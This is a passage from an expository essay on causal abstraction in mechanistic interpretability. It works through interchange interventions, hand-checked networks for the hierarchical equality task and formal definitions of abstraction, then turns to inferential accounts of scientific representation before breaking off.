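# Conditions for causal-abstraction claims about the internals of neural networks

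## Networks as causal models, and the claim to be licensed

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models, one detailed and one simple. It holds, roughly, when the simple model correctly predicts how the detailed one would behave if someone changed its parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what artificial neural networks compute internally, use the relation to support statements such as "this network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third". Such a statement describes the steps between input and output. Showing that the network adds correctly is not enough to establish it, because two networks can produce identical answers through different steps.

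Justifying a causal-abstraction claim takes both mathematics and philosophy. The mathematics comes from work on causality in statistics and computer science, and the philosophy comes from a long debate about how scientific models represent what they model.

### Reading a network as a causal model

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The input, such as a picture or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The units in the next layer do the same with the results, and so on up to the output. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. A unit's activation is the number it produces on a particular input, so it changes from input to input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational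 Explanation*, give a small network in which one unit has the weights 1, −1, 0 and 0 on its four inputs, followed by ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The unit's activation is 1 on the input (1, 0, 0, 0) and 0 on the input (0, 1, 0, 0).

A causal model is a pair (V, F), where V is a set of variables and F contains one function for each variable X, which computes X's value from the values of other variables, called its parents. A neural network already fits this definition. Each activation is a variable, the unit's arithmetic is its function, and its parents are the activations that feed into it. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, we can compute all the values by starting from the input and working forward, which is what running the network does. Here the network is the low-level model, and the high-level model is the simpler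 causal model, or algorithm, proposed as a description of it.

An intervention overrides a variable's rule, usually by fixing its value, and leaves the other rules alone. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes "and" for two inputs. The network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and its output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, which counts as "true" if it is above zero. On the input (0, 1), h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94, so the output is −1.2, or "false". If we fix h₁ at 1.34 instead, the output becomes 0.48, or "true". The input and h₂ haven't changed, so the whole difference is due to h₁.

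Researchers can read every activation in a neural network, overwrite any of them with a chosen number and rerun the rest of the calculation. No unseen variable can confound the result, and researchers don't need to estimate the effect from a noisy sample. Neuroscientists can't intervene on a brain this precisely, though they do use drugs, brain stimulation, gene knockouts and light-sensitive neurons. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* (Millière and Buckner) takes these techniques as the template for work on networks. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls networks "completely closed and controlled systems" because researchers have such full access to them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) argues that this access lets researchers hold claims about a network's structure to the strictest standard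 of experimental falsification.

Each result is exact only for one intervention on one input. A claim about the network's algorithm covers many interventions and inputs, and exact results for the tested cases do not establish what happens in the untested ones.

### An interchange intervention by hand

The value 1.34 in the example above was arbitrary. On the four possible inputs, h₁ takes only the values 0, −0.34, 0.94 and 0.60, so fixing it at 1.34 puts the network in a state it never reaches without intervention. An interchange intervention avoids arbitrary values by giving part of a network the value that part takes on a different input. The input the network is processing is called the base, and the input that supplies the value is called the source.

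An introductory blog post from the Stanford AI Lab works through a case that needs only arithmetic. A network takes in three numbers and adds them, without error. Someone proposes that it first adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate value S₁, carries the third number along separately as w, and then adds S₁ and w. This proposal is the high-level model, and one can intervene on it with a pencil:

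1. Run it on the base input [1, 3, 5]. S₁ is 4, w is 5, and the output is 9.
2. Run it on the source input [4, 5, 6]. S₁ is 9, w is 6, and the output is 15.
3. Return to the base input, but replace S₁ = 4 with the borrowed value 9. Since w is still 5, the output is now 14.

The network's hidden layer has three units, L₁, L₂ and L₃, and the hypothesis is that L₃ corresponds to S₁. To test this, the researcher runs the network on both inputs, copies the activation of L₃ from the source run into the base run, and lets the calculation finish. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 9 to 14. If L₃ carried only the third number, the output should be 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. If it carried the complete sum, the output should be 15, and if the rest of the network didn't use L₃, the output would stay at 9.

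A single output of 14 is only one piece of evidence. In an earlier version of the example, Geiger, Lu and colleagues restrict the inputs to the digits 0 to 9, which gives 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network and the high-level model agree on every pair for S₁, and again for w, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. Outside such small cases, perfect agreement is rare and testing every pair is infeasible, so researchers usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction.

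The same operation is called activation patching in work on language models. In Millière and Buckner's example, a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the researcher stores its activations. The researcher then gives the model the same sentence about Germany and replaces one component's activation with the stored one. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component carries information on which the answer depends.

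Reading information out of the network would not establish as much. A probe, a separate classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, may succeed even where the network does not use that property. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word.

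### The hierarchical equality task

Adding three numbers is a teaching example. A task from psychology, which David Premack introduced in 1983, comes closer to what researchers want to know about networks. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. Two triangles beside two squares call for "yes", as do a triangle and a square beside a circle and a star. Two triangles beside a triangle and a square call for "no".

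Psychologists have used the task to test abstract thought because it concerns a relation between relations. According to the studies that Geiger and colleagues review, humans and chimpanzees pass it, but pigeons and other primates have not been shown to. Children as young as two pass with some symbolic help. Some cognitive scientists held that the task needs a symbol-manipulating architecture and that neural networks would fail to generalize on it.

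The obvious algorithm is a circuit of three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs agree and 0 when they differ. With inputs A₁ to A₄, gate B₁ compares A₁ with A₂, gate B₂ compares A₃ with A₄, and gate C compares B₁ with B₂ to give the answer. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so C is 0 and the answer is "no". An intervention that holds B₂ at 1, regardless of A₃ and A₄, changes the answer to "yes". Setting B₂ to the value it takes on the source input (0, 1, 0, 0) has the same effect, because the second pair agrees there.

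A network could get every answer right and still not work like this. For example, a rival circuit could compare A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, and then compare the two results. It gives the same output as the original on all sixteen binary inputs, since both circuits answer "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even. Interchange interventions can still distinguish them. With the same base and source as before, copying over either intermediate value in the rival circuit leaves the answer at "no", whereas the original circuit predicts "yes" when B₂ changes. A wider range of inputs can also distinguish them. Given the shapes triangle, square, triangle, pentagon, the original circuit answers "yes" (both pairs differ) and the rival answers "no".

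Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary network that solves the hierarchical equality task perfectly, and asked whether it computes the two equalities as intermediate steps. They found an alignment map, an invertible re-description of the network's activations, under which interchange-intervention accuracy was 100 percent. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". This kind of claim needs a license because the experiment measured accuracy for a set of interventions under one mapping, while the conclusion is about how the network works.

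### Explanation as knowing what would change

The step from interventions to explanation rests on interventionism, a view that the philosopher James Woodward developed. Lauren Ross and Woodward set it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023). On this view, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. To explain E's value, one gives the actual value of C and a true generalization connecting C to E, which together show how E would have differed had C been different. For example, the shape of a charged wire helps explain the field around it because bending the wire into a loop would alter the field, but the wire's color doesn't help, since repainting it would leave the field unchanged.

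Such generalizations hold over a range. Under Hooke's law, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched. This holds until the stretch is long enough to break the spring, and the law is still explanatory within that range. Similarly, a claim about a network's algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies the interventions and inputs for which it is supposed to hold.

The three-gate circuit explains a "no" in this way: the first pair matched and the second did not, and if the second had matched, the answer would have been "yes". But if explaining means answering what-if questions, the most detailed description should always be the best explanation, because it lets us answer the most questions. Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake have both raised this objection to interventionism. It is especially serious for neural networks, since the complete list of a network's weights is enough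 to answer every what-if question about that network. Geiger and colleagues, in their 2023 work on the general theory, respond that such low-level accounts are not transparent to people and leave them without an understanding of the principles at work.

The response is reasonable, but it now requires an explanation to be intelligible as well as causally correct, and a tidy algorithm may be easy to understand yet causally wrong. Geiger and colleagues themselves warn against "just-so" stories with no connection to the network's internal workings.

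### Representing, representing accurately, and being entitled to say so

Suppose that a researcher puts forward the three-gate circuit as a description of some trained network. It is easy to run together three questions about this proposal: whether the circuit represents the network at all, whether it represents it accurately, and whether the researcher is entitled to say that it does. (Engineers also call the network itself a "model". In the philosophical sense the circuit is the model, and the network is its target.)

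Philosophers of science distinguish representation from accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), by Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, treats "what turns something into a representation of something else?" and "what makes a representation accurate?" as separate problems. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom is inaccurate, but it is still a model of the atom. An account of representation that excluded it for being inaccurate would leave no room for misrepresentation. By the same reasoning, the circuit can represent, though inaccurately, a network that in fact works like the rival circuit. Whether it represents that network depends on how people use it, particularly for surrogative inference, which is reasoning from a model to a conclusion about the thing it stands for.

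Whether a researcher is entitled to a claim depends on their evidence as well as on the circuit and the network. One researcher might check only the sixteen binary outputs and announce that the network compares first one pair and then the other. The announcement may be right, but only by luck, because the same evidence fits the rival circuit equally well. Another researcher might test thousands of well-chosen interchange interventions, state the claim with due caution about its range, and still be wrong because of some input that no reasonable test would have included. A claim is licensed if the evidence and sound norms of inference entitle the researcher to make it, whether or not it is true.

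Researchers can test a causal-abstraction claim about a toy network on every case it covers. With three shapes, the hierarchical equality task has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 with two. A computer can run all of them, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide code that does so for a network they built by hand to follow the algorithm. A language model's possible inputs include every paragraph anyone might type, so nobody can test them all, and a claim about the model always covers untested cases.

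People also most want to rely on the high-level model for future inputs. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, they seek explanations to learn whether a network is robust to particular kinds of input, treats all groups fairly, and is safe to deploy. All three questions concern inputs the network has yet to receive. If the high-level model is right about those inputs too, a developer can reason about the simple algorithm instead of waiting to see what the network does. If it is right only about the inputs used to find it, the developer will trust unfounded predictions. Geiger and colleagues raise this possibility in their 2025 discussion of explanation. They write that the methods used to search for high-level variables inside a network are becoming powerful enough to overfit, and may find a variable that is present only on the narrow set of inputs used in the search.

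## The exact definition of causal abstraction

To check whether a simple model correctly predicts how a network would behave under changes, we need to know which changes to the network correspond to which changes to the simple model, and how to translate the network's states into the simple model's states. Formal definitions of causal abstraction differ mainly in how much freedom they leave here. Too much freedom lets unrelated models count as abstractions of each other, while too little excludes trained networks, which rarely store one quantity in one unit.

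*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gave the definition that later ones build on, and motivated it with a medical mistake. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials that used diets to raise or lower it gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL harms the heart while HDL protects it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. Because raising total cholesterol has no definite effect, no model that treats the total as the cause can correctly predict the effects of both diets.

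### Exact transformation

Let L be the low-level model and H the high-level model. Write Run(L, i) for the values that all of L's variables take under the intervention i, and similarly for H. An exact transformation has two maps. The map τ (tau) turns states of L into states of H, and the map ω (omega) turns the allowed interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L under these maps if, for every allowed intervention i,

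τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome into the simple model's variables. The right side is the result of translating the intervention, then running the simple model with it. Rubenstein and colleagues stated the condition for models with random noise, so their equation is between probability distributions. An ordinary network has no noise once its input is fixed, so the equation can be between single states.

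The map ω must meet two further conditions. Every allowed intervention on H must correspond to at least one on L, so that H makes no predictions about changes that nobody could carry out. The map must also preserve order. If one intervention does everything that another does and more, the same must be true of their translations.

Rubenstein and colleagues show with a small example why order matters. X₁ is always 1, X₂ varies at random, and X₃ is their sum plus noise. The high-level model has one variable, Y₁, for X₁ + X₂ and another, Y₂, for X₃. If we set X₂ to 0, Y₁ is 1, and if we set both X₁ and X₂ to 0, Y₁ is 0. With a suitable ω, the two models agree on every distribution, but the high-level model is wrong about which interventions can be combined. After setting X₂ to 0, we can also set X₁ to 0, but the corresponding high-level interventions contradict each other because the first holds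 Y₁ at 1 and the second requires it to be 0.

Averages illustrate when a summary variable satisfies the equation. Suppose that n causes influence m effects, that each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise, and that we replace the causes with their average and the effects with theirs. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that this is an exact transformation if every cause has the same total weight, a, across the effects. The average effect is then an/m times the average cause, plus noise. The cholesterol example doesn't meet this condition, because its two causes have weights of opposite sign on a single effect. Even when the weights meet the condition, the allowed interventions on the causes must set all of them together. Setting only one cause leaves the average free to vary, so it doesn't count as an intervention on the average.

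### Why exact transformation is too weak

Exact transformation rules out total cholesterol, but *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that it still allows unrelated models to count as abstractions of each other. Suppose the only allowed intervention on two causal models is the empty one, which changes nothing, and the outside conditions are fixed so that each model has only one possible end state. If τ maps every state of the first model to the end state of the second, the equation holds. A similar map works in the other direction, even if one model describes the weather and the other a bank.

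Beckers and Halpern first require the transformation to be uniform, meaning that it works for every probability distribution over the outside conditions. A network's outside conditions are its inputs, so agreement on one conveniently chosen input is not enough.

Choosing ω separately from τ can also hide causal differences between models. In one of their examples, the only causal difference between two models is that X₂ copies X₁ in the first but is unconnected to it in the second. If the only interventions allowed on the first model set X₁, and the only ones allowed on the second set both variables to the same value, each model is a uniform transformation of the other. The map τ leaves every state unchanged, but ω turns "set X₁ to 0" in the first model into "set X₁ and X₂ to 0" in the second.

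Beckers and Halpern therefore let τ determine ω. A low-level intervention sets some variables to chosen values, and τ maps every low-level state with those values to a high-level state. If the resulting set is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the corresponding high-level intervention sets those variables to those values. Otherwise the low-level intervention has no high-level counterpart. In the copying example, "set X₁ to 0" now corresponds only to itself, and the two models differ in what happens to X₂.

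H is a τ-abstraction of L if it meets three conditions:

- τ reaches every state of H.
- Some map from L's outside conditions to H's reaches all of H's, and under this map the two models agree for every outside condition and every allowed intervention.
- The interventions allowed on H are exactly those that the interventions allowed on L yield through τ.

The first condition excludes high-level models with extra parts. Without it, one could take any model and add a switch that, when off, makes the rest of the model behave arbitrarily, as long as no low-level state corresponds to "off". The resulting high-level model would be more detailed than the model it was supposed to simplify.

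A τ-abstraction may still cover only some of the interventions on H. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a 100 by 100 grid of black or white pixels, with a high-level model that records the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. An intervention on the pixels can set both numbers to compatible values. But the two halves share a quarter of the grid, so no intervention can set one number and leave the other free to take any value. The example is therefore not a strong τ-abstraction, which requires every intervention on H to have a low-level counterpart.

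### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction avoids the overlap, and Beckers and Halpern expect it to be the most common kind in practice. It divides the low-level variables into separate groups, called cells. Each high-level variable X has its own cell, Π_X, and a map, π_X, from the values of that cell's variables to a value of X. One more cell holds the low-level variables that the high-level model ignores. The map τ applies each π_X to its own cell, and ω does the same for interventions that set whole cells. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the earlier equation holds under these maps for every intervention they cover.

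In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 voters are divided into three groups of 33, and the high-level model records only each group's total. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting that group's total in the high-level model. Making just one person vote "yes" has no counterpart there, because the total still depends on the other 32 votes.

Beckers and Halpern require a map to give every combination of values in its cell some high-level value. This is awkward for networks, whose units could take any real number but take only some of them in practice. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the published version of their general theory, allow the maps to be undefined for some activations and explain how to define them for the others. We run each input through the network and the corresponding input through the high-level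 model, and pair the activations in the cell with the value of its high-level variable. Activations that no input produces get no high-level value. If two inputs produce the same activations in a cell but different values of its high-level variable, no suitable map exists and the claim of abstraction is false.

### A network checked by hand

Geiger and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on computational explanation, give a network small enough to check completely. The high-level model is the three-gate circuit for the hierarchical equality task, in which B₁ and B₂ stand for the two pairs and C for the answer. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Its first hidden layer computes

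- H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

At most one of H₁ and H₂ is above zero, so their sum is the absolute difference |x₁ − x₂|. Stanford NLP's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a programming tutorial, uses the same trick in a larger network. Write p for H₁ + H₂ and q for H₃ + H₄. With inputs of 0 and 1, p is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is different, and q does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes

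- K₁ = ReLU(p − q) and K₂ = ReLU(q − p)
- K₃ = p and K₄ = q.

The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so the output is

Y = ReLU(K₁ + K₂ − 0.99K₃ − 0.99K₄) = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

An output of zero or less means "yes", and anything above zero means "no".

| Pairs | Example input | p and q | K₁ to K₄ | Sum before the last ReLU | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal, equal | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
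| equal, different | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0 and 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| different, different | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

If the first pair is different and the second is equal, the output is again 0.01, because the formula treats p and q alike.

The minus signs on 0.99 are essential. The matrix in Geiger and colleagues' paper shows these two weights as +0.99, apparently a misprint. With +0.99, the sum for two different pairs would be 1.98 and the network would wrongly answer "no". *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* confirms the sign. It contains a larger version of the network, whose output is ||a − b| − |c − d|| − (1 − ε)|a − b| − (1 − ε)|c − d|, and setting ε to 0.01 gives −0.99. (This formula is positive only when one pair is equal and the other different, so a positive value has to mean "no" there too, although the paper's own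 read-out rule takes it as "True".)

To show that the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network, we match each Aᵢ with input xᵢ, B₁ with the cell {H₁, H₂}, B₂ with {H₃, H₄} and C with Y. We put the second hidden layer in the ignored cell. B₁ is 1 if H₁ equals H₂ and 0 if they differ, and B₂ depends on H₃ and H₄ in the same way. C is 1 if Y is zero or less.

For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), both models output "no". We now set B₁ to 0, as if the first pair were different. In the circuit, B₁ then equals B₂, which is also 0, so C becomes 1, or "yes". In the network, we set (H₁, H₂) to (1, 0), the values they take when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. This makes p equal to 1 while q stays at 1. The second hidden layer becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), the sum is −1.98 and Y is 0, which also means "yes". Setting (H₁, H₂) to (0, 1) gives the same result. Two interventions on the network therefore correspond to a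 single intervention on the circuit.

The second hidden layer depends on H₁ and H₂ only through their sum, and on H₃ and H₄ only through theirs. Every value that inputs can produce in these cells makes p and q either 0 or 1, so the combinations already calculated cover all interventions on the inputs and the middle variables, alone or together, and the circuit gives the right answer for each. An intervention on the output fixes Y and C directly, so it can't cause a disagreement either.

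The result depends on leaving the maps undefined for values that inputs never produce. Otherwise, the rule for B₁ would also count H₁ = H₂ = 1 as "equal". If an intervention set both to 1 while the second pair was equal, p would be 2, the sum would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network would answer "no" where the circuit predicts "yes". Geiger and colleagues point out that constructive abstraction covers every interchange intervention but is limited to values that inputs produce in the network. The result also depends on the range of inputs. If x₁ to x₄ could be any real numbers, the network would answer "no" whenever both pairs were unequal and one difference was more than 199 times the other.

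*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that one can always build such an alignment by ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and then merging some of the values of those groups. In this network, we ignore the second hidden layer, merge H₁ with H₂ and H₃ with H₄, and then treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the single value "different". An example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo shows why it can be right to merge values. If a bird pecks at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, the network's answer depends on whether x₁ and x₂ differ, not on which is larger.

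### Re-describing the network first

Researchers designed this network so that its units would fall into convenient cells, an arrangement that training rarely produces. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on the same task, and Geiger and colleagues report that nobody found a constructive abstraction of it that used sets of hidden units as cells. The researchers found the circuit only after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer, which means describing the same activations with coordinates along new axes.

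A small example in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* shows why a rotation can be necessary. A model computes "and" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its hidden variables are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

- Y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
- Y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The output Z is 1 if 1.28Y₁ + 0.60Y₂ equals 2 (decimals are rounded), which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose we match Y₁ with the first input and Y₂ with the second. On the base input (0, 1), Y₂ is 0.94. If we copy in Y₁ = 1.28 from the source input (1, 1), the hidden variables should stand for 1 and 1, and Z should be 1. But the weighted sum is about 2.2, so Z stays at 0. Each hidden variable mixes the two inputs, so no way of dividing the hidden variables into cells separates the two inputs.

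An alignment map, here written φ (phi), removes the difficulty by re-describing the network before anyone forms cells. (Geiger and colleagues call it a translation.) The re-described model gets its rules from the original ones. If F stands for all the network's rules applied together, the new rules are

F*(v) = φ(F(φ⁻¹(v))).

We take values of the new variables, convert them into activations, apply the network's own rules, and convert the result back into the new variables. In the "and" example, φ rotates Y₁ and Y₂ back by 20 degrees. The two new hidden variables are then exact copies of x₁ and x₂, and the rule for Z is that they must add up to 2.

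To intervene on a new variable, we let the network compute its activations, convert them with φ, overwrite the new variable and convert the result back. On the input (0, 1), φ converts the activations (0.34, 0.94) to (0, 1). We overwrite the first value to get (1, 1), and convert this back to (1.28, 0.60). The weighted sum is now 2 and Z is 1, as it should be.

This operation changes both hidden variables, and the values it gives them depend on what their old rules would have produced. An ordinary intervention would instead fix chosen variables at chosen values. In their general theory, Geiger and colleagues widen the notion to any operation that turns a model's old rules into new ones, which they call an interventional. This definition is far too broad by itself, so they single out sets of interventionals that combine as ordinary interventions do. Operations on different variables must give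 the same result in either order, and when two operations target the same variable, the later one must cancel the earlier. An operation that reverses a variable's rule, so that 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0, violates the second requirement because doing it twice restores the original rule. An operation that fixes the tens digit of a whole number and leaves its other digits to the old rule meets both requirements, so one can treat the tens digit as a variable of its own.

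Geiger and colleagues prove that every invertible map φ gives an exact transformation, with operations that combine in the required way. The proof mostly consists of φ and φ⁻¹ canceling out. Since the result holds for every network and every invertible map, it gives no information about any particular network. The re-described model is also as detailed as the original. Evidence about the algorithm comes only from checking whether the new variables fall into cells that behave like the high-level model's variables.

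### Abstraction under translation

The definition needed for trained networks combines these two steps. Let 𝒞 be a class of permitted alignment maps. H is an abstraction under translation of L, relative to 𝒞, if some φ in 𝒞 makes H a constructive abstraction of the re-described model φ(L). Exact transformations can be chained, so H is also an exact transformation of L.

Geiger and colleagues offer this definition as an account of what it is to implement a computation. Philosophers have asked what makes it true that a physical system, such as a brain, runs a particular algorithm. An early answer required only that the system's states map onto the algorithm's states so that the transitions match. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that, by that standard, almost anything would run almost any program. David Chalmers replied by requiring the parts of the system to have the same causal relations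 as the parts of the computation. Abstraction under translation makes "the same causal relations" precise. However, it relates one causal model to another, so a claim about a brain first needs a causal model of the brain, and the definition can't be used to check whether that model is correct.

The definition also leaves the choice of 𝒞 open. If 𝒞 contains only the identity map, the definition reduces to constructive abstraction, and we no longer find the algorithm in the trained equality network. If 𝒞 contains rotations, we do find it. If 𝒞 contains every invertible map, a theorem shows that under mild conditions a network implements every algorithm for its task.

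### A circuit that computes the answer too early

Geiger and colleagues also give a case that meets the definition but that many people would reject. This contrast circuit has the same four inputs as the equality circuit and the same output for every input, but different variables in the middle:

- D₁ compares A₁ with A₂.
- D₂ takes all four inputs and computes the final answer in one step.
- C copies D₂.

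Nothing in the contrast circuit depends on D₁. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), D₁ is 1, D₂ is 0 and C is 0. If we set D₁ to 0, C stays at 0, whereas setting B₁ to 0 in the equality circuit changes the answer to "yes". No choice of cells can fix this mismatch, because the equality circuit has two middle variables that each affect the output, and the contrast circuit has only D₁ and D₂ to match with them, but D₁ affects nothing. The equality circuit is therefore not a constructive abstraction of the contrast circuit.

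The equality circuit is an abstraction of the model under translation. The alignment map keeps D₁ and replaces D₂ with XNOR(D₁, D₂), which is 1 if D₁ and D₂ agree. Since D₁ equals B₁ and D₂ is XNOR(B₁, B₂), the replacement equals B₂. The map is invertible, and the re-described model is exactly the equality circuit.

The drawback is that we now have to count replacing a variable's rule as an intervention. To set B₁ to 0, we must fix D₁ at 0 and also give D₂ a new rule, making it 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ and 0 otherwise. To set B₁ to 1, we fix D₁ at 1 and make D₂ 1 when A₃ and A₄ are equal and 0 otherwise. The right rule for D₂ also depends on earlier interventions. If B₂ has already been set to 1, setting B₁ to 0 requires D₂ to be 0 whatever the inputs are. The definition accepts these operations because they combine like ordinary interventions.

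As Geiger and colleagues say, nothing is missing in a minimal interventionist sense. We can completely control the contrast circuit in the equality circuit's terms, and every what-if question about B₁ and B₂ has a correct answer. Someone who thinks causal explanation consists only of such control has no reason to object.

But in these interventions, the researcher has to calculate XNOR(B₁, B₂) to convert B₁ and B₂ back into D₁ and D₂. This calculation is the last step of the equality algorithm, and the contrast circuit only copies the result to the output. The rotated "and" model, however, uses the variables that the alignment map uncovers, because its own rule for Z undoes the rotation and adds the two values. The contrast circuit never combines a result for the first pair with a result for the second, which is a good reason to deny that it runs an algorithm whose final step is to compare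 them.

Geiger and colleagues attribute the reluctance instead to a judgment that a good explanation should also predict behavior in new circumstances. Suppose a child has solved the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we would expect success with shapes and arrows, because only the comparison of the second pair involves something new. Knowing that a child worked like the contrast circuit would give us no reason to expect this, because the final answer would come from a single rule for all four objects. Geiger and colleagues therefore keep abstraction under translation as a minimal definition of implementation, but deny that every true claim of implementation is explanatory.

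On their view, "the contrast circuit implements the equality algorithm" is true but uninformative. Restricting 𝒞 could instead make it false. For example, permitting only linear maps, such as rotations, would exclude the map used here, because XNOR is not a linear function of its two inputs. Either way, a researcher who reports that a network implements an algorithm has to say which alignment maps were permitted, because the truth of the claim can depend on them.

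## Inferential accounts of scientific models

Definitions of causal abstraction compare two models that somebody has already paired, but they do not explain what makes one a model of the other. Philosophers of science raise the same question when they ask what makes a map, an equation or a scale model about a particular city, animal population or bridge. Inferential accounts explain this by the reasoning the model supports. On these accounts, a street plan is about a city because people can use the plan to work out things about the city.

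### Why stipulation and likeness fall short

One simple answer is that a model represents whatever someone stipulates it represents. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen hold that a salt shaker on the dinner table can represent Madagascar in this way. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody could learn anything about Madagascar from the stipulation alone. If a pepper mill to the left of the shaker stands for Mozambique, we can infer that Madagascar lies east of Mozambique, but this inference also relies on the arrangement of the objects and a rule for reading it.

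Another answer is that a model represents whatever it resembles. Any two things are alike in some respect, so this only helps if we restrict it to relevant respects. Even then, resemblance runs in both directions and representation usually doesn't. An aircraft wing resembles a photograph of it, but doesn't represent the photograph. Resemblance can also be accidental. In Hilary Putnam's example, an ant that has never seen Winston Churchill crawls over sand and leaves a trail that looks like him, but the trail doesn't represent him.

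A stricter kind of likeness is isomorphism, a one-to-one matching between the parts of two structures that preserves the relations among them. The equations for a pendulum also fit a certain electric circuit, so shared structure doesn't determine which of the two a model represents. Bernhard Riemann and other mathematicians studied non-Euclidean geometries long before Einstein used them to describe spacetime, and if shared structure were enough for representation, Riemann would have discovered general relativity. Isomorphism is also too demanding, because a model that gets its target's structure wrong isn't isomorphic to it and so wouldn't count as representing it at all, even inaccurately.

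Likeness can still help users reason from a model to its target. In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), the philosopher Mauricio Suárez distinguishes the means of a representation from its constituents. The means is the relation a user relies on for this reasoning, and it is often similarity or isomorphism. The constituents would be the relation that makes the model a representation, and Suárez argues that neither of these can fill that role. By the same reasoning, causal abstraction could show that an algorithm describes a network accurately without being what makes the algorithm a description of that network.

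### Suárez's two conditions

Suárez proposes two necessary conditions. A represents B only if

- A's representational force points towards B, and
- A allows competent and informed agents to draw specific inferences about B.

Representational force is a model's capacity to lead a competent, informed user to think about the target. It depends on how people use the model. A spiral staircase can be used to represent the mechanics of a spring or the structure of DNA, but it has no force if nobody uses it in either way. Force also gives representation its direction, since an engineer's drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge leads its users to think about the bridge, but not vice versa.

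Force alone would not exclude arbitrary signs. People could adopt the drawing of the bridge as an emblem of Edinburgh, but they would learn nothing about the city from it that they couldn't learn from another emblem. The inferences must therefore be specific, meaning that an arbitrarily chosen sign would not support them. Suppose a sheet of paper stands for the sea and two pens stand for ships. The pens can cross paths and collide, so we can infer that the ships can too. We could not infer this if the pens stood for the sea and the paper for the ships.

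The model only needs an internal structure that would allow a suitable user to draw the inferences, whether or not anyone does. For example, an equation in quantum mechanics still represents a particle when a beginner misapplies it. Suárez deliberately leaves open how much competence and information a user needs, because this varies with the inquiry.

Suárez's 2024 book, *Inference and Representation*, keeps both conditions and adds detail about the inferences. As Hudson (2024) explains in a review, Suárez separates vertical rules, which govern reasoning within the model, from horizontal rules, which apply the results to the target. For example, if two pens on paper represent two ships, we use vertical rules to infer that the pens will meet and horizontal rules to conclude from this that the ships could collide.

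### Adding an interpretation or a key

Suárez says little about how users get from the model to the target. R. I. G. Hughes's earlier DDI account divides this process into denotation, demonstration and interpretation. The model's elements denote things in the target, and the user demonstrates a result within the model, then interprets it as a claim about the target. Hughes did not offer the three activities as necessary and sufficient conditions. Suárez objects that a model can represent even if nobody ever demonstrates anything with it, and that a model of something that doesn't exist, such as the ether, has nothing to denote.

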